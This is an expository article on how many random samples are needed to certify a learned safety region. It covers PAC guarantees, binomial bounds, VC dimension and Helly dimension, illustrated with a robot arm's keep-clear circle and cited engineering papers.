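# How many random samples a learned safety region needs: VC dimension, Helly dimension and the i.i.d. assumption

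## What a guarantee from random samples says

A safety region is a set of situations that a learned rule classifies as safe, or a zone that people must keep clear under such a rule. Engineers derive these regions from examples when nobody can list every situation a machine will encounter. In *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023) simulated columns of vehicles in which the leader brakes. Their safety region is a set of combinations of speed, spacing, braking force and radio quality for which a classifier predicts no collision.

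The region is learned from a finite number of examples but has to work on new cases. In *The scenario approach*, a survey of data-driven decision making, Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) warn that a decision can perform well on every observed case and still perform worse on later ones. The sample-size question is therefore how many examples are needed to state, with a chosen confidence, that the region will rarely be wrong on new cases.

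An error is a new case on which the region is wrong, such as an unsafe case inside a region declared safe. The risk of a region is the probability that one new random case is an error. Machine-learning texts call this the true error or the generalisation error, and control engineers call it the probability of violation. The standard guarantees assume that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that no sample influences another and that all of them come from one fixed probability distribution, which also produces the future cases. The distribution can be unknown. In *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), it can be any distribution, and the samples are the learner's only information about it.

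### A robot arm and a circle

Suppose a robot arm makes N independent runs, and a camera records the position of its hand on the floor plan once during each run. An engineer paints on the floor the smallest circle that contains all N positions, and people must keep out of it. An error is a new recorded position outside the circle, and the risk is the probability that the next run produces one.

Henze and Klatt (2026), in *Extreme-value asymptotics for smallest enclosing balls of spherically symmetric samples*, study this construction in any number of dimensions. In the plane, either two points at opposite ends of a diameter or three points that form an acute triangle fix the circle, and the remaining points lie inside it.

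The engineer can measure the circle's area with a tape, but can't measure its risk directly, because the risk depends on the unknown distribution of positions. The risk is also per run and concerns only the recorded moment. An arm that is inside the circle when the camera fires may leave it a second later, and the engineer could not detect this from any number of such records.

### Two probabilities, one inside the other

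Once the circle is painted, its risk is fixed, even if nobody knows the value. Before the runs, the circle is uncertain, because another N runs would have given a different circle with a different risk. The risk of a learned region is therefore a random quantity. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019), a paper on power systems, makes the same point about any solution computed from random samples.

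There are two levels of probability. At the inner level, the circle is fixed and the next run is random. At the outer level, the whole set of N runs is random, and some sets are misleading. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine a visitor to an island who tries to learn which papayas taste good. If 70% do but the visitor happens to taste only bad ones, the visitor may conclude that every papaya is bad and be wrong about 70% of them. Similarly, the arm may happen to stay close to its base in all N runs. A larger N makes this less likely but not impossible.

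A guarantee therefore needs two numbers. The risk level ε is the largest risk that one is willing to accept. The number δ is the probability of drawing a misleading sample set, for which the risk exceeds ε, and 1−δ is the confidence. The guarantee then has the form

Pr over sample sets [ risk of the learned region > ε ] ≤ δ.

The overall chance that the next position will be an error, calculated before any of the runs, is at most ε + δ. Control papers often write η for ε or β for δ, and some authors call δ itself the "confidence".

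Learning theorists call a region with such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately correct" means that the risk is at most ε, and "probably" means that this holds for all but a fraction δ of the sample sets one might draw. The idea goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which used a single parameter h for both bounds. A learned program had to be right on all but 1/h of the relevant cases with probability at least 1−1/h. Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise.

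Valiant's example is an urn with a very large number of marbles of S different types. The goal is to draw a sample that represents the types of all but 1% of the marbles. Valiant's bound shows that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where h = 100, or about 2,920 draws for ten types. In more than 99% of the samples that could come out, the types still missing make up less than 1% of the marbles in the urn.

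In the modern definition, a class of rules is PAC learnable if some algorithm and a single sample size m(ε, δ) achieve this for every distribution and every correct rule in the class. The arm example differs in that there is no true circle for the engineer to discover. A position counts as an error if it falls outside the painted circle.

### A region fixed in advance

The mathematics is easiest when the engineer paints the circle before any run, say from the manufacturer's drawings, and uses the N runs only to test it. We call the circle bad if its risk exceeds ε, and we need the probability that a bad circle passes all N runs without an error.

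Each run ends inside a bad circle with probability below 1−ε. The runs are identically distributed, so this holds for every one of them. They are also independent, so the probabilities multiply, and a bad circle passes the whole test with probability less than

(1−ε)^N.

It suffices to make this at most δ, which means N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1−ε)). *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2015) states the bound in this form. For small ε, the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/ε.

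With ε = 0.01, the engineer needs N = 688 runs without an error for δ = 10^-3 and 1,375 for δ = 10^-6. Doubling the runs squares the probability of being misled, so extra confidence takes relatively few extra runs. Reducing the risk takes many more, since lowering ε to 0.001 at δ = 10^-3 raises the number of runs tenfold, to 6,905. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to software. To certify a failure rate of one in a billion at 95% confidence, a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure.

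The confidence is a property of the test, not the probability that a circle that passed is good. If a thousand workshops each tested a circle whose risk is slightly above 1%, about one of them would see 688 clean runs. Its circle would still be bad, like all the others. The bound limits how often bad circles pass, but how many of the passing circles are bad also depends on how many bad ones were tested.

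A clean record also supports conclusions only about the kind of case that the testers sampled. With a risk of 1% per run, the chance of at least one error in 100 independent runs is 63%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder version of this problem. Developers sometimes test whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task by starting it at each of the task's milestones and counting successes. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the developers want to conclude, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in use. The paper's analytic bound supports this conclusion for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

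### Allowing some errors

Zero errors is a harsh standard. A circle with a risk of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would still fail the 688-run test about half the time. The engineer may prefer a longer test that tolerates up to m errors. A circle with risk exactly ε shows at most m errors in N runs with probability

B(N, ε, m) = Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, m.

C(N, i) counts the ways to choose which i of the N runs are the errors, and the remaining factors give the probability of each pattern. The sum is the lower tail of the binomial distribution, which shrinks as the risk grows. Circles with a risk above ε therefore pass even less often, so the requirement becomes B(N, ε, m) ≤ δ. With m = 0, the sum reduces to (1−ε)^N.

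*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control policies learned by trial and error, uses this tail to certify a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence. The table lists its figures next to those for the arm.

| Errors in the test | Runs for ε = 5%, δ = 10% (*CORE-RL*) | Runs for ε = 1%, δ = 0.1% (the arm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 688 |
| 1 | 77 | 920 |
| 2 | 105 | 1,119 |
| 3 | 132 | 1,302 |

Alamo and colleagues prove that N ≥ (m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m ln(1/δ)))/ε is always enough, so a sufficient N can be calculated directly instead of searched for by computer. The formula is conservative. For the arm with three errors, it gives 1,635 runs when 1,302 suffice.

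The tester has to fix the number of runs before testing starts. Suppose a tester plans 45 runs, sees one failure, and adds 32 more in the hope of passing at 77. A system with a failure rate of exactly 5% then has a 14.5% probability of passing at one of the two stages, although the plan allowed only 10%. Retesting is legitimate if the tester accounts for the extra tests. Alamo and colleagues consider engineers who repeatedly revise a design and test it again. Each test uses fresh samples and is assigned part of δ, with the parts adding up to at most δ.

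### Why the bound fails for a region fitted to the samples

The engineer in the running example paints the circle after the runs, making it large enough to contain all N recorded positions. The circle therefore passes the test with probability 1, whatever its risk, so the record of zero errors is no evidence about that particular circle. The derivation above fails at its first step because that step requires a bad circle fixed before the runs, and here the runs determine which circle is tested.

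Suppose a rule memorises its data by making the keep-clear zone exactly the N recorded points. It makes no error on those points, but if positions are spread continuously over the floor, the next one will almost surely miss them all. The risk is therefore 100%, whether N is 688 or 10 million. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a version with labels, in which a predictor repeats the right answer for each case it has seen and answers "no" to everything else. In their example, "yes" is correct for half of all cases, so the predictor has no errors on its training data but a true error of one half.

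The smallest circle does far better than that, but (1−ε)^N still underestimates the probability that its risk exceeds ε. Suppose the positions scatter around the arm's base in a two-dimensional bell curve, equally wide in every direction. Henze and Klatt restate a classical result of Daniels for this case: the radius of the smallest circle around the sample has the same distribution as the radius of the smallest circle centred on the base that contains all but one of the points. A circle of a given size is most likely to contain a new position when it is centred on the base, so the smallest circle's risk is at least that of a centred circle of equal size. The probability of a risk above ε is therefore at least B(N, ε, 1), the binomial tail with one error. For N = 688 and ε = 0.01 that is 0.79%, nearly eight times the 0.1% given by the formula for a fixed region.

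One way to prove a guarantee for a region fitted to samples is to relate its error to sets that don't depend on the samples. *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes by Worrell, explains the classic example. An unknown rectangle with sides parallel to the axes labels points in the plane, positive inside and negative outside, and the learner returns the smallest such rectangle around the positive samples. The learned rectangle always lies within the true one, so its only errors are the points of the true rectangle that it leaves out. Along each side of the true rectangle, mark off a strip that has probability ε/4. These four strips depend only on the true rectangle and the distribution. If every strip contains at least one sample, the learned rectangle reaches into all four, and the part it misses has probability at most ε. A given strip contains no samples with probability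 (1−ε/4)^N, so the probability that at least one strip is empty is at most 4(1−ε/4)^N. A sample size of (4/ε) ln(4/δ) makes this at most δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^-3, that is 3,318 samples, almost five times as many as a region fixed in advance needs.

That argument uses the four sides of a rectangle. For other shapes, the two best-known general approaches use the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a family of regions can produce, and the Helly dimension, which measures how many samples can determine an optimal region.

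### Two meanings of "rarely unsafe"

For a region of cases declared safe, a small risk can mean two things. The joint probability is the chance that a random case is unsafe and also inside the region. The conditional probability is the chance that a case is unsafe given that it is inside. They are linked by a division:

Pr(unsafe, given inside) = Pr(unsafe and inside) / Pr(inside).

If the region accepts nearly all cases, the joint risk is close to the share of accepted cases that are unsafe. If it accepts few cases, the joint risk can be much smaller than that share. Suppose a region accepts 2% of cases and its joint risk is 1%. Out of 10,000 cases it accepts 200, and 100 of those may be unsafe. A region that accepts less than 1% of cases meets a joint bound of 1% even if every case it accepts is unsafe.

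Even specialists confuse the joint probability with the conditional one. Carlevaro and colleagues define a probabilistic safety region by a formula for the joint probability, which is also what their theorem bounds, but they describe the formula in words as the probability that a case is unsafe given that it is in the region. A reader who takes that description literally would expect much more protection than the theorem provides. An operator who wants to know how often the whole system will let an unsafe case through needs the joint probability, while someone about to rely on one particular "safe" verdict needs the conditional probability.

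Conditional guarantees require more samples when the region is selective. If the region accepts 2% of cases, a conditional risk of at most 1% requires a joint risk of at most 0.02%. For a region fixed in advance and δ = 10^-3, this takes 34,536 samples without an error, compared with 688 for a joint risk of 1%. The engineer could test only accepted cases, and 688 of those would be enough, but finding them would take about 34,400 random draws.

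The same division can reduce the number of runs a tester needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program with a mathematical proof that it works on all but some of its inputs. If those remaining inputs have a total probability of 1% and the tester can sample directly from them, certifying a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about 30 million clean runs instead of three billion.

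A low total risk can also hide states from which failure is certain, since a machine with a total risk of 1% might never fail from 99% of its starting states and always fail from the rest. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) addresses this by requiring, with confidence 1−δ over the samples, that all but a fraction α₁ of states have a probability of at most α₂ of leaving the safe set at the next step. A total risk of at most α₁α₂ is enough, because if more than a fraction α₁ of the states had a risk above α₂, those states alone would push the total over α₁α₂. The required sample size grows in proportion to 1/(α₁α₂). Setting both α₁ and α₂ to 1% means bounding the total risk by 0.01%, which takes about a hundred times as many samples as bounding it by 1%.

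## The VC dimension: paying for every region that could have been chosen

The formula (1−ε)^N fails for the arm's circle because the runs determine which circle the engineer tests. One remedy is to require the samples to expose every bad circle the engineer could have painted. Then the painted circle can't be bad, however the engineer chose it. This takes a larger sample, and how much larger depends on how varied the available circles are.

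### A finite list of candidates

Suppose the engineer draws up a list of m circles before the runs and afterwards paints any circle on the list that contains all N positions. A given bad circle passes with probability less than (1−ε)^N. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The probability that any bad circle on the list passes is therefore less than

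m(1−ε)^N.

This is at most δ if N ≥ ln(m/δ) / ln(1/(1−ε)), which is close to (ln m + ln(1/δ))/ε for small ε. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives this argument for any finite class of regions.

The number of extra runs needed for a list of m circles grows only in proportion to ln m, because each further run shrinks every term of the sum by a constant factor. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^-6, a single circle fixed in advance needs 1,375 runs, a list of a thousand needs 2,062, and a list of a million needs 2,750. Making the list ten times longer adds about 229 runs.

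The union bound holds even if the circles overlap heavily, but it is then looser than necessary. Two nearly identical circles almost always pass or fail together, yet the sum counts both. A real floor has infinitely many possible circles, so the sum is infinite. Counting only the circles a computer can store makes the sum finite, but the bound then depends on an arbitrary choice of precision. Storing the radius and the two coordinates of the centre in 32 bits each gives 2^96 circles and a bound of 7,996 runs. Using 64 bits each raises the bound to 14,617 runs for the same arm.

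### Counting labellings instead of regions

Two circles that contain the same sample points are indistinguishable from the samples alone, so the relevant count is the number of ways the class can divide the points into "inside" and "outside". Each division is a labelling, and N points have 2^N possible labellings. The growth function Π(N) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any N points. A class shatters a set of points if it produces all of their labellings. Its VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every size.

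Half-planes have d = 3, because they shatter some sets of three points but no set of four. Three points that don't lie on one line have eight labellings, and half-planes produce them all, since a straight line can cut off none of the points, any one, any two or all three. With four points, if one lies in the triangle formed by the others (or between two others on a line), no half-plane contains the outer points without the inner one. Otherwise the points are the corners A, B, C and D of a quadrilateral, in that order, and its diagonals AC and BD cross. A half-plane that contained A and C but not B and D would contain the crossing point, and so would its complement, which is impossible.

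Discs (circles with their interiors) can also shatter three points, because a very large disc looks almost like a half-plane near the points. They cannot shatter four. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, any disc that contains those three also contains the fourth. If the points form a convex quadrilateral ABCD, a disc may contain A and C but neither B nor D, but shattering also requires a second disc that contains B and D but neither A nor C. If the two discs overlap, the line through the points where their boundaries cross separates the part that belongs only to the first disc from the part that belongs only to the second. If they don't overlap, some other line separates them. Either way, A and C lie on one side and B and D on the other, so the diagonals AC and BD could not cross, as they must in a convex quadrilateral. Discs therefore have d = 3 as well.

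Blumer and colleagues list further cases. Intervals on a line have d = 2, rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have d = 4, and balls and half-spaces in n dimensions have d = n + 1. Convex polygons with any number of corners have infinite VC dimension because, however many points lie on a circle, a polygon with its corners at any chosen subset leaves out the rest. An engineer who may add corners to the keep-clear zone without limit gets no guarantee from this theory.

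A finite d has a strong consequence. Sauer's lemma states that a class of VC dimension d satisfies

Π(N) ≤ C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d),

which is at most (eN/d)^d once N ≥ d. For discs, ten points have at most 176 labellings out of 1,024, and a hundred points have at most 166,751 out of about 10^30.

The proof is by induction on the number of points. Removing one point x merges labellings that differ only at x. The distinct labellings that remain still can't shatter more than d points. Those that came from two originals can't shatter more than d−1 points, because adding x to d shattered points would give d+1. The original number of labellings is the sum of these two counts. Induction bounds each count, and adding the bounds using the rule that builds Pascal's triangle gives the sum above.

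### The double-sample argument

Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings of a finite set of points, but a circle's risk depends on the whole floor. The proof by Blumer and colleagues, adapted from earlier work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, connects the two by using a second, imaginary sample. For the arm, the proof goes as follows.

1. Imagine N further runs after the real ones. Suppose some bad circle contains all the real positions. Each further run falls outside that circle with probability above ε, so with probability above one half at least εN/2 of them do, provided that N ≥ 2/ε. The chance that any bad circle passes is therefore at most twice the chance of a lopsided result, in which some circle has no errors in the first half of the 2N runs and at least εN/2 in the second. This step needs both halves of the i.i.d. assumption. The further runs must not depend on the real ones or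 on each other, and they must come from the same distribution that defines the risk.

2. Hold the 2N positions fixed and shuffle their order. Independence and identical distribution together make every order equally likely. Equal likelihood of all orders, which statisticians call exchangeability, is a weaker condition than i.i.d., and this step needs nothing more.

3. Take one labelling of the 2N positions, with at least εN/2 points outside the circle. The lopsided result requires the shuffle to put all of these points in the second half. The first one lands there with probability 1/2, and each later one with a smaller probability, because some places are already full. The chance for this labelling is therefore at most 2^(−εN/2).

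4. There are at most Π(2N) labellings, however many circles there are. The union bound over labellings gives

Pr[ some bad circle has no errors on the N samples ] ≤ 2 Π(2N) 2^(−εN/2).

If d is finite, Π(2N) grows like a power of N, so the exponential factor drives the bound to zero as N increases. If d is infinite, Π(2N) is 2^(2N) and the bound is never below 1.

The result covers all circles at once, so the engineer can choose one after looking at the data. It could be the smallest circle around the positions, one with a rounder radius, or one that suits the floor tiles. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, a diploma thesis from Vienna, describes the same fact geometrically. A large enough random sample is very likely to be an "ε-net", a set that has at least one point in every error region whose probability is at least ε. If the sample then contains none of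 a safety region's errors, that region's risk must be below ε.

### What the arm needs

Because N appears on both sides of the last inequality, practitioners use explicit formulas that are slightly weaker. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities*, restate the least conservative bounds they know of, which Alamo, Tempo and Camacho proved in 2009. For regions with no error on the samples, it is enough that

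N ≥ (5/ε) (ln(4/δ) + d ln(40/ε)).

For the arm, d = 3, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^-6. The first logarithm is 15.20 and the second is 8.29, so N = 500 × (15.20 + 3 × 8.29), or 20,042 runs. The older formula of Blumer and colleagues gives 24,827. Blohm tracks the constants in the double-sample proof more closely and solves for N by computer, which reduces the number to 12,771.

| What the engineer may choose from | Runs for ε = 1%, δ = 10^-6 |
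|---|---|
| One circle fixed in advance | 1,375 |
| A list of 1,000 circles | 2,062 |
| A list of 1,000,000 circles | 2,750 |
| All circles, Blohm's formula | 12,771 |
| All circles, Alamo, Tempo and Camacho | 20,042 |
| All circles, Blumer and colleagues | 24,827 |

All three figures for the full class are sufficient, but none is known to be necessary. When the positions follow the symmetric bell curve from the previous section, Daniels's result shows that the smallest circle needs at least 1,661 runs. The VC figures are eight to fifteen times as large, partly because the arithmetic in the proofs is loose and partly because the guarantee covers every distribution and every way of choosing a circle, while the engineer has only one distribution and one method.

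### When no region fits every sample

So far the chosen region has made no errors on the samples. In practice the samples may contain faulty records, or no region in the class may fit them all. The engineer then wants the observed error rate of every region to be close to its true risk, within ε in either direction. The corresponding bound of Alamo, Tempo and Camacho is

N ≥ (1.2/ε²) (ln(4e^(2ε)/δ) + d ln(12/ε²)).

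For the arm this gives 603,691 runs, thirty times as many as before.

The jump from 1/ε to 1/ε² comes from the size of random fluctuations. If a region with risk p is tested on N samples, its observed error rate typically deviates from p by about √(p(1−p)/N). At p = 50%, a thousand samples leave a typical deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Reducing that deviation to ε takes about 1/(4ε²) samples, so halving ε quadruples N. At p = 1%, the same thousand samples leave a deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. Even fewer samples are needed when the region makes no errors on them, because the engineer only has to rule out a risk above ε, not estimate the risk, and a region with a risk above ε would make no errors with probability at most about e^(−εN).

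Between these cases there is a gradual transition. Chamanbaz and colleagues also quote a version for regions whose observed error rate is at most ρ, and ask how often the true risk exceeds the observed rate by more than ε:

N ≥ (5(ρ+ε)/ε²) (ln(4/δ) + d ln(40(ρ+ε)/ε²)).

With ρ = 0 it reduces to the earlier formula. If the engineer tolerates errors on 1% of the runs and accepts a risk one percentage point higher, the arm needs 42,164 runs. Tolerating a few errors therefore roughly doubles the number of runs needed, compared with a thirtyfold increase in the general case.

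### How much better a learner could do

The number of samples any method needs depends on d, ε and δ. Blumer and colleagues prove one part of the lower bound using two kinds of case, a common one and a rare one with probability ε. If the sample contains only the common case, the learner has to guess the label of the rare one, and that guess is wrong under some possible true rule. Drawing the rare case at least once with confidence 1−δ takes about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples.

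The other part uses a shattered set of d points. Put most of the probability on one of them and spread a small multiple of ε over the rest. Because the class allows every labelling, the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the others. The learner must meet a large share of the rare points in person, which takes a number of samples proportional to d/ε. The two parts together give a lower bound of the order of

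d/ε + (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

The upper bounds above contain d ln(1/ε) where this lower bound has only d. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes how Hanneke removed this gap in 2016 with a learner that attains the lower bound, up to a constant factor, for every class of finite VC dimension. The learner takes a majority vote among well-chosen classifiers from the class. The region produced by a vote among several discs may not be a disc, so the method doesn't suit an engineer who has to paint a circle. For half-spaces, the paper shows that the support vector machine, a much simpler and long-established method, attains the same rate and always returns a half-space.

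A learner that is only required to make no errors on the samples may need the extra logarithm. Suppose a machine can meet 100 situations, each with probability 1%, and at most one of them is unsafe. The possible rules are "all safe" and "all safe except situation x", a class with d = 1. Suppose also that all the situations are in fact safe and that ε is slightly below 1%, so misjudging even one situation is too much error. A learner can declare one situation it has not yet seen unsafe and still make no error on the samples. To rule this out, the samples must include all 100 situations, which takes about 750 samples for 95% confidence. A learner that answers "all safe" until it meets an unsafe case needs only 299 samples for the same confidence, even if one situation is unsafe. The VC bound gives the same sample size for both learners because it covers every learner that makes no errors on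 the samples.

These results describe orders of growth, and the constants can be large. In a footnote, Blumer and colleagues report an improved lower bound whose d-dependent part is (d−1)/(32ε). For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that part is about 3,100 samples, while the explicit upper bound with δ = 10^-6 is about 4.15 million.

### Rich classes

Three parameters describe a disc, but most engineering designs have more. Chamanbaz and colleagues study controllers whose requirements take the form of matrix inequalities with uncertain coefficients. They prove that the VC dimension d is at most 2m log₂(4en²) for m design variables and n-by-n matrices. The bound doesn't depend on the number of uncertain quantities, so a model with hundreds of unknown masses and frictions needs no more samples than a model with one. Still, for 13 variables and 10-by-10 matrices, d is at most 262, and with ε = 0.01 and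 δ = 10^-8 the controller needs about 1.1 million samples. They concede that using such bounds directly may have limited practical value, and propose alternating between optimising on fewer samples and validating the result on others.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. They use random samples of the disturbances to learn a barrier function, which is positive on a set of states that the system should not leave. If the function is a weighted sum of m fixed terms, d is at most m. A fourth-degree polynomial in three variables has 35 terms, so d is at most 35, and with the arm's ε and δ they would need about 153,000 disturbance samples.

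Wu and colleagues' VC guarantee covers every choice of weights, but only one starting state at a time. For each fixed state, the misleading sample sets have a total probability of at most δ. These sets may differ from state to state, so the chance that the samples mislead about at least one state can be much larger than δ. For this reason, Wu and colleagues use scenario optimisation, rather than an extension of the VC guarantee, for several steps of a random trajectory.

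Neural networks raise the bounds on sample size much further. A linear classifier with n inputs already has d = n + 1, one for each weight and one for the threshold. For larger networks, a crude count shows the scale. A network with W weights of b bits each can represent at most 2^(bW) rules, so its VC dimension is at most bW, and the finite-list bound gives roughly bW ln 2/ε samples. With a million 32-bit weights and ε = 0.01, that is 2.2 billion samples. With a trillion 16-bit weights it is about 1.1 quadrillion, and nobody has that many independent labelled cases.

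Many networks have more weights than training examples and still perform well on fresh data, so these figures don't mean that a large network is bad at new cases. The bound has to hold for the worst distribution and the worst rule that fits the samples, while actual training finds particular rules on particular data. The VC bound can't support a safety case for such a network.

Other measures of complexity take account of how comfortably a region fits the samples. Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, requires every sampled constraint to hold with a margin γ to spare. The analysis uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the samples. In the basic case, the constraint is a product of one vector that depends on the design, with length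 at most Λ, and another that depends on the sample, with length at most τ. If all samples satisfy the margin, then with confidence 1−δ

risk ≤ 2τΛ/(γ√N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

This bound doesn't depend on the number of design variables, but it again scales as 1/ε². When τΛ is ten times the margin, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^-6, it requires about 5.1 million samples. The explicit VC bound requires more only when d exceeds about 1,230.

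Wu and colleagues use the same measure to estimate the average value of a barrier function after one step. Even when the weights and the function's terms have lengths of at most 1, an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 527,000 samples at the arm's δ. They note that the approach extends to neural networks with bounded weights. For deep networks, which are chains of layers, bounded weights may not give a useful number. Lauer's bound for similarly nested functions multiplies the factors by which each function can stretch a difference. Thirty functions that can each double a difference contribute a factor of about a billion to the complexity, and the required N grows with the square of the complexity. Such bounds are useful when the chain is short or its layers barely stretch their inputs, but otherwise they can exceed the VC bound they were meant to improve.

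### Specifications about time

A safety region can also consist of whole runs of a machine. Blohm considers requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever the pole tilts too far, it recovers within τ seconds". The engineer writes a template with free thresholds and time limits, observes N random runs and chooses any values for which every observed run satisfies the requirement. If N is large enough for the template's VC dimension, then with confidence 1−δ a new run violates the chosen requirement with probability less than ε.

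For discs and rectangles, d equals the number of parameters, but this pattern does not hold for templates about time. Blohm shows that the template "the signal is zero at time τ", whose only parameter is τ, has infinite VC dimension if signals can jump infinitely often. Each signal can then have its own pattern of jumps, so that for any subset of the signals there is a time τ at which exactly those signals are zero.

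Real recordings change only a limited number of times. For signals that are constant except for at most ζ changes, Blohm rewrites the formula as a finite combination of inequalities and applies a theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum. With p free parameters, n distinct inequalities on the signal and ℓ ≥ 1 temporal operators such as "until", this gives

d ≤ 2p log₂(8e((n+3)ζ + (4ℓ−3)ζ²)).

The VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of ζ, because shattering one more signal requires roughly twice as many distinguishable moments. For templates that only require several quantities to stay below free thresholds throughout a run, the VC dimension is at most the number of thresholds, however long the run.

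Blohm calculates sample sizes for templates that other researchers used. With ε = δ = 0.01, a rule that limits a car's speed whenever it steers sharply has d = 1 and needs 3,919 runs. A rule that the steering angle must drop below a threshold within a fixed time has d ≤ 68 for recordings of 13,205 points and needs 259,533 runs. A template with twelve free parameters and recordings of a million points has d ≤ 1,161 and needs about 5.4 million runs.

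The thesis also tests the method on a simulated cart that a trained agent moves to balance a pole. One template requires the pole's angle and the cart's position to stay within two limits for all 500 steps. With d = 2, it needs 6,824 runs, which take about two minutes to simulate. The other template has five parameters and requires the system to return to a stable state soon after a disturbance. Its bound is d ≤ 247, so it needs 1,038,007 runs, which take more than five hours.

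Blohm then used the learned limits to detect when the agent began to make random moves. With limits from the full samples, the detector raised no false alarms in twenty trials. With limits from a tenth of the runs, the simple template raised false alarms, so its full sample was not excessive. The complex template was just as reliable with about 104,000 runs as with a million, which Blohm attributes mainly to a loose upper bound on its VC dimension.

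## The Helly dimension: counting the samples that can pin down an optimum

A VC bound covers every circle the engineer might paint after seeing the recorded positions. If the engineer decides before the runs to paint the smallest circle around those positions, a bound only has to cover that circle. Two or three positions determine it, and deleting any of the others would leave it unchanged, so the rest of the N runs come close to being an independent test of it. The Helly dimension turns this observation into a bound for a large family of optimisation problems.

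### Helly's theorem

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Discs and half-planes are convex, but a crescent is not. Helly's theorem applies to a finite collection of at least n + 1 convex sets in n dimensions. If every n + 1 of the sets have a point in common, then some point lies in all of them.

In one dimension, the convex sets are intervals, such as the time a guest spends at a party. Suppose each guest comes once, stays without a break, and overlaps with every other guest. Then all the guests are there when the last one arrives, because anyone who had already left would not have overlapped with the last one.

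In the plane, the theorem requires every three sets to share a point. Overlap in pairs isn't enough, because any two sides of a triangle meet at a corner but no point lies on all three. If every three paper discs on a table share a point, a single pin can go through all the discs, however many there are.

Optimisation uses the contrapositive of Helly's theorem. If finitely many convex sets in n dimensions have no point in common, then some n + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common.

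### Scenario programs and support constraints

A scenario program is an optimisation problem in which every random sample contributes one constraint. In its general form, one looks for the design x that

minimises c·x subject to f(x, s_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

The vector x holds the n design variables, s_i is the i-th sample, and the fixed vector c defines the objective to be minimized. For the arm, the variables are the two coordinates of the circle's centre and its radius. The objective is the radius, and each recorded position adds the constraint that its distance from the centre is at most the radius. A violation is a new sample whose constraint the chosen design does not satisfy, such as a new arm position outside the circle.

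The program is convex if every sample allows a convex set of designs. Each position of the arm allows a convex cone of designs in the three-dimensional space of centres and radii. The cone's tip is a circle of radius zero at that position, and larger radii allow a wider range of centres. A program with a linear cost can also handle any convex cost, since one extra variable can convert a convex cost into a linear one.

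A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the optimal solution. For the smallest circle, the support constraints are the two or three positions that determine it. Removing any of them lets the circle shrink.

Helly's theorem limits the number of support constraints. Suppose x* is the only optimal design under all N constraints. The designs with a lower objective value than x* form a convex set, because the objective is linear. None of these better designs satisfies all the constraints, so this set and the N constraint sets have no point in common. By the theorem, some group of at most n + 1 of these N + 1 sets also has no point in common. The group must include the set of better designs, because the constraint sets all contain x*. The rest of the group is at most n constraints, which together rule out every better design. Removing any other constraint leaves x* optimal,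 so only these can be support constraints. *C20 Robust Optimization* (Margellos, 2024), a set of Oxford lecture slides, illustrates this proof for two variables with parabolas as constraints.

For the circle the limit is three, however many positions the engineer records. *Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) defines the Helly dimension ζ as the smallest integer such that, for every sample size, the program has at most ζ support constraints with probability one. A convex program that always has a solution therefore has ζ ≤ n. For the arm, ζ = 3 if its positions spread over the floor. If the hand only slides along a straight rail, its two extreme positions always determine the circle, so ζ = 2.

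### The binomial bound

If the samples are i.i.d. and the program meets two further conditions, explained with the proof below, then

Pr[ risk > ε ] ≤ Σ C(N, j) ε^j (1−ε)^(N−j), summed over j = 0, …, ζ−1.

The right-hand side is the binomial tail B(N, ε, ζ−1), which also applies when testing a region fixed in advance. Learning an optimal region with Helly dimension ζ therefore takes no more samples than testing a fixed region while allowing ζ−1 errors. With δ = 10^-3, learning the smallest circle takes 1,119 runs, the same number as testing a fixed circle while allowing two errors.

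For δ = 10^-6 and ε = 0.01, the three terms for N = 1,905 are

0.99^1905 × (1 + 19.24 + 185.04) = 0.994 × 10^-6.

With 1,904 runs the sum is 1.003 × 10^-6, so 1,905 is the smallest sufficient number. A circle fixed in advance needs 1,375 runs, and the lowest of the VC figures was 12,771. If the positions follow the symmetric bell curve, Daniels's result shows that at least 1,661 runs are necessary, so the Helly bound is at most 15% too high.

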